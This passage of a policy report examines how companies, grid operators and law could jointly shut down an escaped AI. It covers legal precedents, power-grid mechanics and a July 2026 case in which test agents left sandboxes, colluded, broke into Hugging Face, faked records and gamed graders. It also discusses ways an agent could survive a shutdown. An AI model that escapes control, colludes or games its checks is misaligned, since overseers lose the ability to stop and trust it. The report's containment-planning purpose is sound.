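The Buffalo attack is the hardest test of the protocol. A gunman killed ten people at a grocery store while streaming on Twitch, which removed the stream in under two minutes. Facebook had taken 17 minutes to do the same in 2019, Fortune (2022) reported. But viewers had already copied the video. GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m., more than two hours after the shooting began. By the following evening, members had added 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos, according to the anti-hate organization ADL. ADL criticized platforms because footage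 stayed online for days. Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* found copies on Facebook and Twitter, both GIFCT members, and on Telegram, which was not a member.

Two of these failures could recur with an escaped AI. First, the original host acted within minutes, but the agreement with other companies took hours to start, and by then copies had spread widely. Second, small changes to a video produced hundreds of versions that each needed a new hash. Members of a shutdown protocol could use hashes to search for a stolen weights file, but an exact hash stops matching when the file changes, and an AI with access to its own weights could alter or encrypt them.

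Activating the protocol did not oblige any member to remove a video. In Memphis, the hashes helped members find the footage, and each then applied its own policies. Competitors had agreed on a trigger, a decision-maker and a shared tool, but each kept the final decision about removal, which probably made it easier to join. A platform that left a video up also undid less of the others' work than a host would by leaving an escaped AI running.

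Tech Policy Press considers the protocol imperfect but a marked improvement on the late 2010s. Nobody can measure its effect exactly because platforms also improved their own detection after Christchurch. For example, the protocol did not contribute to Twitch's fast response in Buffalo, because it was activated two hours later.

Other critics object to the companies' power. Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, warns that unaccountable groups of platforms could control online speech in a way as troubling as a monopoly, but also looks for ways to make their cooperation legitimate. In Stanford CIS's *The Future of Free Speech Online May Depend on This Database*, Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, calls the shared database a "totally opaque, really powerful system that's applying rules that aren't the law". GIFCT does publish its activations, but its full account of Memphis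 came out three months late. A one-month disclosure deadline, like the one suggested earlier for shutdowns, would have forced it to report sooner.

GIFCT activated the protocol nine times between October 2019 and May 2025. It also developed looser kinds of alert, and replaced the whole set in September 2025. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes three new types, for attackers' own footage, attackers with a significant online presence, and events that are still unclear.

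The number of alerts then rose sharply. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 26 activations of all kinds from October 2019 through August 2025, or about four a year, and 29 in the next 13 months. Of those 29, 14 were advisories about unclear events and only eight concerned attackers' footage. GIFCT calls the three types non-hierarchical, so members can learn from a label what to look for but not how urgent it is. That may be enough for content moderators who watch for such material every day, but night staff at a data center would need to know at once whether they were being asked to disconnect someone or only to read something.

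### When a joint disconnection becomes a boycott

Companies that agree to disconnect a customer take a legal risk that they mostly avoid when they only exchange warnings. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can normally decide on its own to stop serving a customer. If it agrees with other companies that they will all refuse that customer, the refusal can be an illegal boycott, and the customer can sue for three times its losses.

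The Supreme Court considered a joint disconnection in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Texas, relied on private telephone lines to members of the exchange. The exchange ordered its members to remove the lines without warning Silver, giving him a reason or holding a hearing. The Court found that this would ordinarily be an automatic violation of the Sherman Act. Congress had given exchanges a duty to supervise their members, and that duty might have justified the order if the exchange had followed a fair procedure. Members of a shutdown protocol have no such duty from Congress.

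In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association of gas utilities and appliance makers refused to approve a company's burner after a safety test, and the utilities would not supply gas for it. The company alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. If a duty desk relied on a competitor's test of an AI model and utilities or cloud companies then cut the model off, the model's developer could make a similar complaint.

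Later rulings leave more room for a carefully written protocol. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court held that collective exclusion is not always automatically illegal. Courts look at whether the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. If it has neither, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A few small colocation companies that isolated a hijacked machine for 24 hours would probably be safe. The largest cloud companies would face more legal risk if they suspended a developer whose models competed with their own.

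Good intentions alone would not protect members of a protocol from an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Members would do better to argue that they had stopped a break-in, because stopping one does not depend on reducing competition. The safeguards against misuse suggested earlier, which were narrow grounds, a short time limit and a prompt hearing, would support that argument.

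The members could also reduce the antitrust risk by deciding separately. The desk would send evidence, and each host would apply a clause in its own contract with the customer. But a joint protocol is effective because the hosts promise one another to act, and the firmer those promises are, the more their decisions look like one agreement under antitrust law.

### What the 2015 information-sharing law covers

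The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of the legal risk of sharing warnings. It lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for a cybersecurity purpose, and section 106 protects them from lawsuits over sharing or receiving this material in accordance with the Act. Section 104(e) adds an antitrust exemption that covers both exchanging this material and providing "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat.

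Section 108(e) makes it difficult to argue that a coordinated disconnection is a form of assistance, because it states that the Act does not permit boycotting, price-fixing, dividing markets or exchanging customer lists. The desk could therefore send an agent's internet address to five hosts with little risk, but an agreement among the hosts to refuse service to the agent's operator would need another justification.

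The Act helps the colocation operator even less with its tenant. Section 104(b) allows a company to run defensive measures on its own systems, or on another company's with written consent. But the definition of a defensive measure excludes those that, without authorization, make someone else's system unusable or substantially harm it. Section 106 protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing, but does not mention disconnection. The operator would still need a clause in the lease. Under section 106, the Act also creates no duty to share a warning or act on one.

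The definitions fit some AI emergencies better than others. An agent that breaks into hospitals is clearly a cybersecurity threat, and its addresses and methods are indicators. A model that hides its intentions from its developer may not count as a cybersecurity threat if it has not yet tried to compromise any system. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association for sharing threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI but would benefit from an update, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

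As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire on December 11. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived and extended it through short-term funding bills. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They consider renewal urgent because of AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to include a ban on government pressure on social media companies, the kind of informal pressure that critics of a shutdown protocol also fear.

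If the Act expires, it will still protect sharing that took place before the deadline. Daniel has not seen much change in how existing partners share, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. This is a particular problem for a shutdown protocol because many of its members would not have shared information with one another before.

### Government approval under the Defense Production Act

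Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection for joint action. It lets companies make government-approved "voluntary agreements" and gives them a defense against antitrust lawsuits for carrying them out. The agreements must help provide for the national defense, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Section 708 does not expire, although most of the Act needs periodic renewal.

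The approval process has several checks. The president, or an official delegated the power, must find that conditions may threaten the national defense or preparedness for it. A delegated official also needs the attorney general's approval before consulting companies. The government announces meetings at least seven days ahead, and officials from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission attend. Before the agreement takes effect, its government sponsor must certify that it is necessary, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Approval lasts up to five years and can be renewed.

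A company that uses the defense must prove that it followed the rules and acted within the agreement's scope. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law, so a cloud company could not use an approved protocol to excuse removing a rival. Section 708(o) also provides a defense against breach of contract claims if action taken under the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. This would help the colocation operator if the firm whose machines it had disconnected sued, though the operator would still have to limit the firm's losses as far as possible.

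Approval can take months, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump delegated the necessary powers on March 27, 2020. FEMA held a public meeting in May, and its agreement on making and distributing critical healthcare resources took effect on August 17, 143 days after the delegation. The agreement let competing manufacturers and distributors coordinate under FEMA's supervision. It set a general framework, and each kind of product needed a separate plan of action. FEMA published the first plan, for protective equipment, in December.

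Five months would be too long to wait if an AI could copy itself in hours, so companies would need approval beforehand. One precedent is the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, another section 708 agreement, under which shipping companies promise to provide capacity to the US military in an emergency. Their commitments increase over three stages. An AI protocol could also have separate stages for isolating machines, suspending accounts and shutting down a facility, so that members knew in advance that the defense covered each step.

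Approval would leave some problems unsolved. Officials would chair the meetings at which companies wrote the protocol, so a government that wanted a shared shutdown switch for other purposes would have a chance to broaden it. Section 708's two defenses also do not cover some claims, such as a negligence suit by a patient harmed when a hospital lost a service. The defenses protect members only from US law, so a host in Frankfurt that joined the shutdown would still have to comply with European competition rules.

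## Whether cutting computing and power would stop the system, and at what cost

Legal protection would make it safer for companies to disconnect a customer together, but disconnecting the customer might not stop the AI. The AI might be running on machines that nobody can find, or in a building with its own generators. Hospitals and banks that share equipment with the customer could lose service even if the AI keeps running.

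### When a power cut would be useful

Colgan and colleagues argue that cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware but whose software no developer can shut down. Their example is the colocation case. They set aside a civilizational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles.

Anyone considering a power cut would already have seen milder measures fail, and the white paper gives four ways this could happen. The developer could be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons. It could be unable to act because the AI is operating autonomously. The AI could have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people could take too long to agree that they had lost control. If these were independent accidents, each with a 10% chance, all four would occur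 together in only one emergency in 10,000. But a capable AI could cause all of them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, so Colgan and colleagues treat the combination as something a hostile system would try to arrange.

The analysis covers only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and it notes that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. Cutting computing and power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

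How fast an agent can move to other machines depends partly on how much data it has to copy. Suppose its weights fill one terabyte. Copying them takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or just over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, and the agent also needs suitable chips at the destination. Members of a joint protocol might act within that time if they can isolate machines with one person's approval, but a court would not act that quickly.

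An agent that uses a developer's model over the internet can move to another computer much faster, because the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. The agent's own program may be only a few megabytes, so it could restart on a cheap rented computer within seconds. Cutting power to its old computer would then do little to stop it. Revoking the credential it uses to reach the model would stop it, unless it has stolen another.

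### Finding the machines

Technicians need to know which machines to disconnect. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades several ways of locating AI chips by how ready the technology is. It finds no technological obstacle to tracking shipments from manufacturers, inspecting data centers or monitoring them continuously. It says that gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centers would take significant effort. Chips that securely report their own location get the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype exists.

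These methods would show where the chips are, but not which of them an escaped AI is using. For that, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the AI's internet address. The trace can lead to the wrong machine, since the AI may route its traffic through other computers it has broken into. In their optimistic scenario, the AI has reached only a few data centers that people can easily locate. In a more pessimistic one, many copies run on home computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

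Shutting down an AI confined to data centers is, in their view, fairly straightforward technically, but it may not be feasible once the AI has spread widely across personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global shutdown almost impossible, similarly concludes that broad measures against a rogue AI on the internet would severely disrupt essential services and probably would not fully work, because the internet is global and has many alternative routes.

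Infrastructure providers' records could narrow the search much faster than a government inventory of chips. A cloud company knows which account rented which machine, and a colocation operator knows whose equipment is in each rack. Grid planners may soon know more too. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asked them to collect information on what each large data center is used for, such as training AI, running it or mining cryptocurrency. Investigators could use this information to decide which data centers to contact first, but they would need other records to work out which tenant to suspect.

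Barnett and colleagues also recommend that cloud companies check customers' identities more strictly, to make it harder for an AI to rent machines. Such checks would not have helped in the colocation case, because the agent was using its own firm's verified account.

### What happens when a data center loses the grid

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects power lines from lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Utility equipment automatically tried to switch the line back on, and the repeated failures caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Around 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid, all of it from data centers. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centers had switched themselves to backup power and that utility equipment had disconnected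 none of this demand.

In most data centers, an uninterruptible power supply switches to batteries the instant the voltage dips and returns to the grid when the voltage recovers. The batteries only need to last until a generator starts. Other sites use a spinning flywheel linked to a diesel engine, and staff typically have to switch these sites back to the grid by hand. Some sites in Virginia also counted the dips. After three within a minute, they moved to backup power and stayed there until someone reconnected them. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

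An AI in one of those buildings would probably have kept running. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by Amazon Web Services (AWS) electrical engineer Shalin Savalia, describes a typical switch to backup power, in which the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". If a utility disconnected a data center to stop an AI, the AI would therefore probably keep running until the generators ran out of diesel. Many sites store enough for at least a day, and trucks can bring more.

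The data center operator is better placed than the utility to cut power. Electricity from the grid or the generators passes through the backup system and then through circuit breakers to individual racks. The utility can cut only the supply that enters the building, before the backup system, whereas the operator can open a breaker after it and turn off one customer's racks while everyone else keeps power. Some racks also contain their own small batteries, which technicians would have to switch off too.

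The utility may not have the legal authority to cut power. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the Brown researchers found that US electricity law offers essentially no way to power down a data center quickly because of a rogue AI. Legislators did not anticipate a facility whose computers could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away. A court order is the most likely alternative, but it could come too late.

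Federal emergency orders have so far aimed to keep data centers running on other power. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that another US order, issued in October after the July 2026 heatwave instruction that Hale reported, let a power distributor direct large users to their backup supplies. To stop an AI, officials would need a different order that also required the operator to turn off its generators and batteries.

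Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it. A joint protocol could help with both because it would include the operator, who is already on site.

### How power grids disconnect customers automatically

Utilities have disconnected customers under pre-agreed rules for decades. A North American grid runs at 60 hertz (cycles a second) when supply matches demand. If a large power plant fails, the frequency falls. If it falls too far, other plants disconnect to protect themselves and the whole grid can collapse. Under-frequency load shedding cuts off some customers to prevent this. NERC's standard for these programs, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, describes it as a last resort for preserving the system.

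Relays, which are automatic switches, measure the local frequency and disconnect a block of customers when it drops to a set value. In Texas, large users paid to provide this service need a relay set at 59.7 hertz or higher, according to Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, runs most of the state's grid. The last three rows below show the Texas settings during the February 2021 winter storm.

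| Frequency | Who loses power |
|---|---|
| 59.7 Hz or higher | Large users paid to accept interruptions |
| 59.3 Hz | Customers who use at least 5% of total demand |
| 58.9 Hz | Another 10% |
| 58.5 Hz | Another 10% |

ERCOT can also use milder measures before the frequency drops. When its immediately available reserves fall below 3,000 megawatts, it can call on customers who have agreed to cut their use within 10 or 30 minutes. It plans to add a voluntary program that would start slightly earlier, at 3,100 megawatts.

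Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a power grid, so thousands of relays can act together without exchanging messages that an attacker could forge. Loss of control has no such shared measurement, but companies could still copy the way utilities plan load shedding, by deciding long before an emergency what to disconnect at each step.

Texas changed that order after the 2021 storm. During the storm, operators had to cut off customers by hand to keep the frequency just above 59.3 hertz, and millions of households lost power in freezing weather. Travis Kavulla, of the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that nearby industrial users kept running, and that a law passed in 2025 could prevent a repeat.

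That law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, has several provisions for large electricity users:

- Utilities must have a procedure for cutting off any new customer connected directly to the high-voltage network, and must install the necessary equipment before connecting it. The rule applies to customers connected after December 31, 2025.
- Customers that use at least 75 megawatts at one site must disclose backup generators that can supply half or more of their demand.
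- Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have utilities order those customers to run their generators or reduce demand.
- ERCOT must also set up a program that pays large users to reduce demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

SB 6 gives utilities a working switch for cutting power, but using it would not stop an AI that can run on backup power. Butler explains that ERCOT is also building software to send instructions to large users, although in June 2026 it had not decided when to send them. Members of a shutdown protocol could use the same equipment and contacts, but they would need a separate agreement on backup generators.

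The law exempts critical natural gas facilities from the cut-off rule for new customers. During the 2021 storm, utilities cut power to some of the gas facilities that supplied power plants, which made the shortage worse. A shutdown protocol could cause a similar problem by disconnecting a cloud account that a hospital's security team was using to fight the AI. The members should therefore keep a list of customers whose services the response depends on.

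### Why a large shutdown has to be gradual

Grid operators also have to worry about losing too much demand at once, which makes frequency and voltage rise. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) warns that this swing can make more equipment disconnect, turning a routine fault into a much larger disturbance.

This happened on a small scale in Virginia on July 22, 2026. A mechanical failure took a power line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centers using 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid as well. Total demand fell by about 3.8% across PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the grid back within normal balance limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that the rules allow. It was the largest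 event of its kind in PJM's history, more than twice the size of the one in 2024.

The same loss would be much more dangerous in Texas, which has only weak links to other grids. In December 2022, faults near Odessa, Texas, cut demand by about 1,600 megawatts. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) reports that the frequency rose to 60.235 hertz and took 12 and a half minutes to return to normal. The 2024 event in Virginia was almost as large, but the frequency of the much bigger eastern grid rose only to 60.047 hertz, a fifth as much as in Texas.

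ERCOT has concluded that losing more than 3,200 megawatts of demand at once could make its grid's frequency unstable. *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) proposes making this figure a formal planning limit. For newer projects, ERCOT already prohibits connections that would let one fault cut off more than 1,000 megawatts.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, may soon have trouble keeping sudden drops in demand within the 3,200-megawatt limit. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, identifies four groups of large users and finds that demand from any one group could fall by about 5,400 to 6,000 megawatts after a single fault. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) notes that this would happen only if the users were drawing their full approved capacity, and that each group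 was using less than 3,200 megawatts in June.

If the members of a joint protocol shut down 6,000 megawatts of Texas data centers at once in an extreme emergency, they would exceed ERCOT's limit by almost 90%. Two steps of 3,000 megawatts would each stay under the limit but leave too little room for a second wave of losses. In Virginia in 2026, the second wave was 37% as large as the first. If the same thing happened in Texas, a 3,000-megawatt step would lead to a total loss of about 4,100 megawatts, which is over the limit.

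To stay within the limit after such a second wave, each step could be no larger than 3,200/1.37, or about 2,300 megawatts, so the members could use three steps of 2,000 megawatts. If they waited 15 minutes between steps, slightly longer than the frequency took to recover in 2022, they would start the last step half an hour after the first. A more cautious plan with 1,000-megawatt steps would take 75 minutes. These figures are rough because the safe amount varies with the time of day and which power plants are running.

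A software command that stopped every model in a region could also cause a dangerous drop in demand, even with the electricity left on, because idle chips use much less power than busy ones. The duty desk should therefore contact the grid operator before any large step in a shutdown, even if no power company takes part. NERC has advised grid operators to set up direct communication with large data centers and to give them instructions in emergencies, but this advice is not mandatory.

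A gradual shutdown gives an AI time to react. The members could reduce this risk by first shutting down the machines the AI is known to be using and blocking their network connections, before reducing power elsewhere. There may be few such machines. A thousand AI chips use only about 1.5 megawatts including cooling, so an operator could switch them off at once with no noticeable effect on the grid. Only a shutdown of several very large sites needs to be gradual.

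Restarting requires similar care, because a large block of demand that returns suddenly can also unbalance the grid. NERC recommends that operating agreements with large users limit how quickly those users reconnect. A shutdown protocol should include those limits in its restart plan.

### What a cloud outage costs other people

A failure at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 shows that many people depend on one group of data centers. Late on October 19, Pacific time, two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database service in Northern Virginia, so other programs could no longer find it. The failure affected the payment app Venmo, the messaging service Signal, Lloyds Bank customers in Britain and the British tax authority.

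Engineers restored the database in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 hours. Amazon's servers had lost contact with the system that manages them, and when the database came back, they all tried to reconnect at once. The management system could not keep up, so engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system. Customers had trouble starting new machines until the next afternoon.

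Machines that customers had started before the outage kept running. An escaped AI on one of those machines might have kept working while banks and government offices lost service. A regional outage can therefore cause great harm without stopping the system members are targeting.

CyberCube, a company that analyzes cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million. The top of that range works out to about $40 million per hour of disruption. The full cost was probably higher, since many businesses had no insurance for it or could not claim for losses in the first several hours.

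Hospitals suffered more in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found signs of disruption at more than 750 US hospitals, in some cases affecting systems that staff use directly for patient care. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. This is close to the $5 billion assumed for a broad shutdown in the earlier calculation.

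Neither event was a deliberate shutdown. In a deliberate one, members could reduce the harm by warning hospitals beforehand and leaving the most sensitive machines running. But engineers in both cases were trying to restore service as fast as possible, while members dealing with an escaped AI might have to keep machines off for days.

Isolating one customer costs far less. A firm with $100 million in annual revenue earns about $11,400 an hour, so a 24-hour isolation would cost it roughly $270,000 in sales, plus whatever its own clients lose. An outage like the one at Amazon could cost more than that in its first minute. The comparison would be different for a hospital or a payment company, where a short interruption could hurt many other people.

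### Which measures do the most good for the least harm

The four main measures differ in what they stop and whom else they affect.

| Measure | What it stops | How the AI might survive | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | Access to accounts and to models on other companies' servers | Unknown credentials, or its own copy of the weights | People who use the same credentials |
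| Isolating a customer | Anything the AI does from that customer's machines | Copies elsewhere | The customer and its clients |
| Stopping a cluster | Copies under every account on a group of linked machines | Copies on other clusters | Every customer on the cluster |
| Cutting a site's power | Every copy in the building, if backup power is off too | Copies in other buildings | Every tenant |

If an agent depends on a developer's servers, the best first step is usually to revoke its access to the model. This works wherever the agent's program has moved, and it may affect nobody else. In the colocation case, however, the agent has a copy of the weights on its firm's machines and has created credentials that nobody has listed, so revoking the known credentials would leave it running.

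Isolating the firm's machines would be more effective than revoking credentials, because the agent could not use any credential from those machines, including ones the victims don't know about. The operator should disconnect the machines just before anyone revokes the credentials, since a failed login could warn the agent. The victims should then revoke every credential they can find, in case copies of the agent elsewhere have some. The composite protocol leaves the machines switched on to preserve evidence, which also lets the operator reconnect the firm quickly if the alarm was false.

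Stopping a cluster is justified when the agent has reached several customers' accounts or taken over the software that assigns work to machines. Isolating one account would not help in either case, because the agent could restart under another.

Cutting a whole site's power rarely raises the chance of containing an agent enough to justify the harm. Suppose a building has 200 tenants, and isolating the suspect one has an 80% chance of containing the agent. Cutting power to the whole building might raise that to 85%, but the other 199 tenants would lose service. If investigators found the agent on several tenants' machines, isolating one tenant might have only a 30% chance of working. Cutting the site's power would then add 55 percentage points instead of five, and could be worth the damage. These probabilities are invented, but members could estimate in a real case how much more likely the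 larger measure is to succeed.

Even then, the data center operator should cut the power from inside, where it can turn off the generators and batteries too. The utility should disconnect the site only if the operator refuses to act or has lost control of the building. In that case, police would have to go in and turn off the generators, or stop the fuel trucks and wait for the diesel to run out.

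## How a joint protocol would have applied to the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were stopped without anyone having to cut the power. Hugging Face shut them out of its network on July 13, and OpenAI, which was running the agents, began stopping them on July 19. But neither company realized until July 20 that they were dealing with the same agents. Both have since published detailed accounts, so the break-in is a good test of the composite protocol.

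### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a very persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

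METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

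The timeline below is in UTC. It combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes a later, more detailed account by Hugging Face.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this, but the leaders of the July response were unaware of its significance |
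| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to an internal software server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server | OpenAI found the compromise on July 5, took the server offline, revoked credentials and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again, took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal, and collected 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | OpenAI did not respond until July 19 |
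| July 11–12 | Entered Hugging Face's production systems and gained control of several groups of machines | Hugging Face's tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them in time |
| July 13 | Took their last recorded action there at 14:14 | Hugging Face had cut off network access |
| July 16–17 | Had turned to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the break-in, having told law enforcement; OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
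| July 19 | Took administrator control of a group of OpenAI research machines | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 |
| July 20–21 | — | The companies discovered the connection, and OpenAI announced it the next day |

OpenAI noticed the agents misbehaving long before Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face was the first to recognize a serious break-in. The companies connected the misbehavior to the break-in almost by accident, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

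The agents also used four accounts on four services run by other companies, according to a July update from OpenAI (2026). They used one account to relay traffic and prepare attacks and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. They also used public websites for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots. Modal said the agents had compromised a customer's application running on its platform, but not the platform itself.

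OpenAI needed several more days to shut everything down. On July 20, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and blocked ExploitGym from running. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was off, but on July 29 they found another version of the model still in use.

### Which triggers would have fired

The existing legal definitions and the access trigger suggested for the protocol would have applied at very different times.

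| Definition | When it could first have applied | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| Access trigger, yellow line | May 13 | OpenAI |
| Access trigger, red line | June 27 | OpenAI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | May 26 for events in training; July only on a narrow reading of the testing exclusion | OpenAI |
| California and New York laws | July, if the agents' deception counts | OpenAI, after reading the agents' records |
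| EU code of practice | July, if it covers internal models | Hugging Face saw the breach, OpenAI could identify the model |

An agent that gains unauthorized access crosses the yellow line, which calls for a warning. On May 13, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face credential that someone had exposed online. On May 26, agents used six more. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in, but a warning could have prompted Hugging Face to search for other exposed credentials. In July, the agents found 14 exposed credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself.

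An operator crosses the red line if it fails to show within 30 minutes that it has regained control. On June 27, on-call staff knew that agents were using an internal server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff could not have shown that they were in control, because agents had gained administrator access the evening before and kept it for more than a week. The protocol would have treated this as an emergency two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

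The events of early July show a weakness in this test. After rebuilding the server, OpenAI would probably have reported in good faith that it had regained control, but agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8, the day after testing resumed. A company should therefore have to show that it has closed the agents' routes out, including routes they have not yet used, which takes much longer than 30 minutes.

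The trigger also works only if somebody knows which company is running the agent. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it still did not know which model had attacked it. Better wording would be "and no company has shown within 30 minutes that it has regained control." An agent that nobody claims would then count as out of control.

### The testing exclusion

The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion of structured testing can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broader reading, which CyberScoop adopts, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not have ordered a shutdown over the break-in because it happened during such a test.

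The narrower reading limits the exclusion to activity inside the sandbox, since nobody at OpenAI had planned a test on another company's computers. The bill's origin supports this reading. Its sponsors introduced it in response to the break-in, and Ted Lieu warned that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", according to an article posted by his office. But a court would begin with the text, which does not mention such a limit. Even the broader reading might not exempt the events of May, which happened during training.

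The Act may also not cover the research model, because it applies to technology that a company offers to others and OpenAI used this model only internally. An order covering only GPT-5.6 Sol would have left most of the attacking agents running.

The Secretary would have learned of the incident too late. OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it. If that period had started with the July 5 discovery, the deadline would have been July 20, and OpenAI had stopped the tests by then. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, according to another article posted by Ted Lieu's office.

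Whether California's law applied, or New York's if it had been in force, would have depended on deception by the agents, because the break-in caused no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar damage. Some agents faked parts of their own records, and METR found successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI replies that the agents were trying to fool automatic graders rather than people, and that the attempts it observed did not alter the logs that its graders and monitors use. It is debatable whether the deception "materially" raised catastrophic risk, as the laws require. California's testing exclusion would probably not have applied, since ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking, not deception.

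Under the EU code, a report on the break-in would have been due around July 25. But The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) says it is unsettled whether European reporting duties apply to a model that its developer never put on the market.

### Running the protocol against the timeline

The protocol would have helped most with identifying the agents and least with stopping them inside Hugging Face.

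| Step | What happened | Likely effect of the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Hugging Face went public three days after the intrusion ended | Up to three days saved |
| Verification | The companies matched their evidence on July 20 | Up to four more days saved |
| Isolation at Hugging Face | Its own staff cut off access | None |
| Isolation at OpenAI | Took five and a half hours to begin on July 19 | Up to five hours saved |
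| Action by carriers and utilities | None | None, unless the desk overreacted |
| Restart | OpenAI resumed testing on July 7 | Probably a longer pause |
| Review | OpenAI invited outside investigators | A wider scope |

By July 20, Hugging Face's evidence included the address of an OpenAI server and the storage account that the agents had used. If Hugging Face had sent these to a duty desk on July 16, OpenAI could have recognized its own server the same day. It would have had three days to stop the agents before they took control of its research machines. But Hugging Face may not have found the address that early, because the agents had disguised much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

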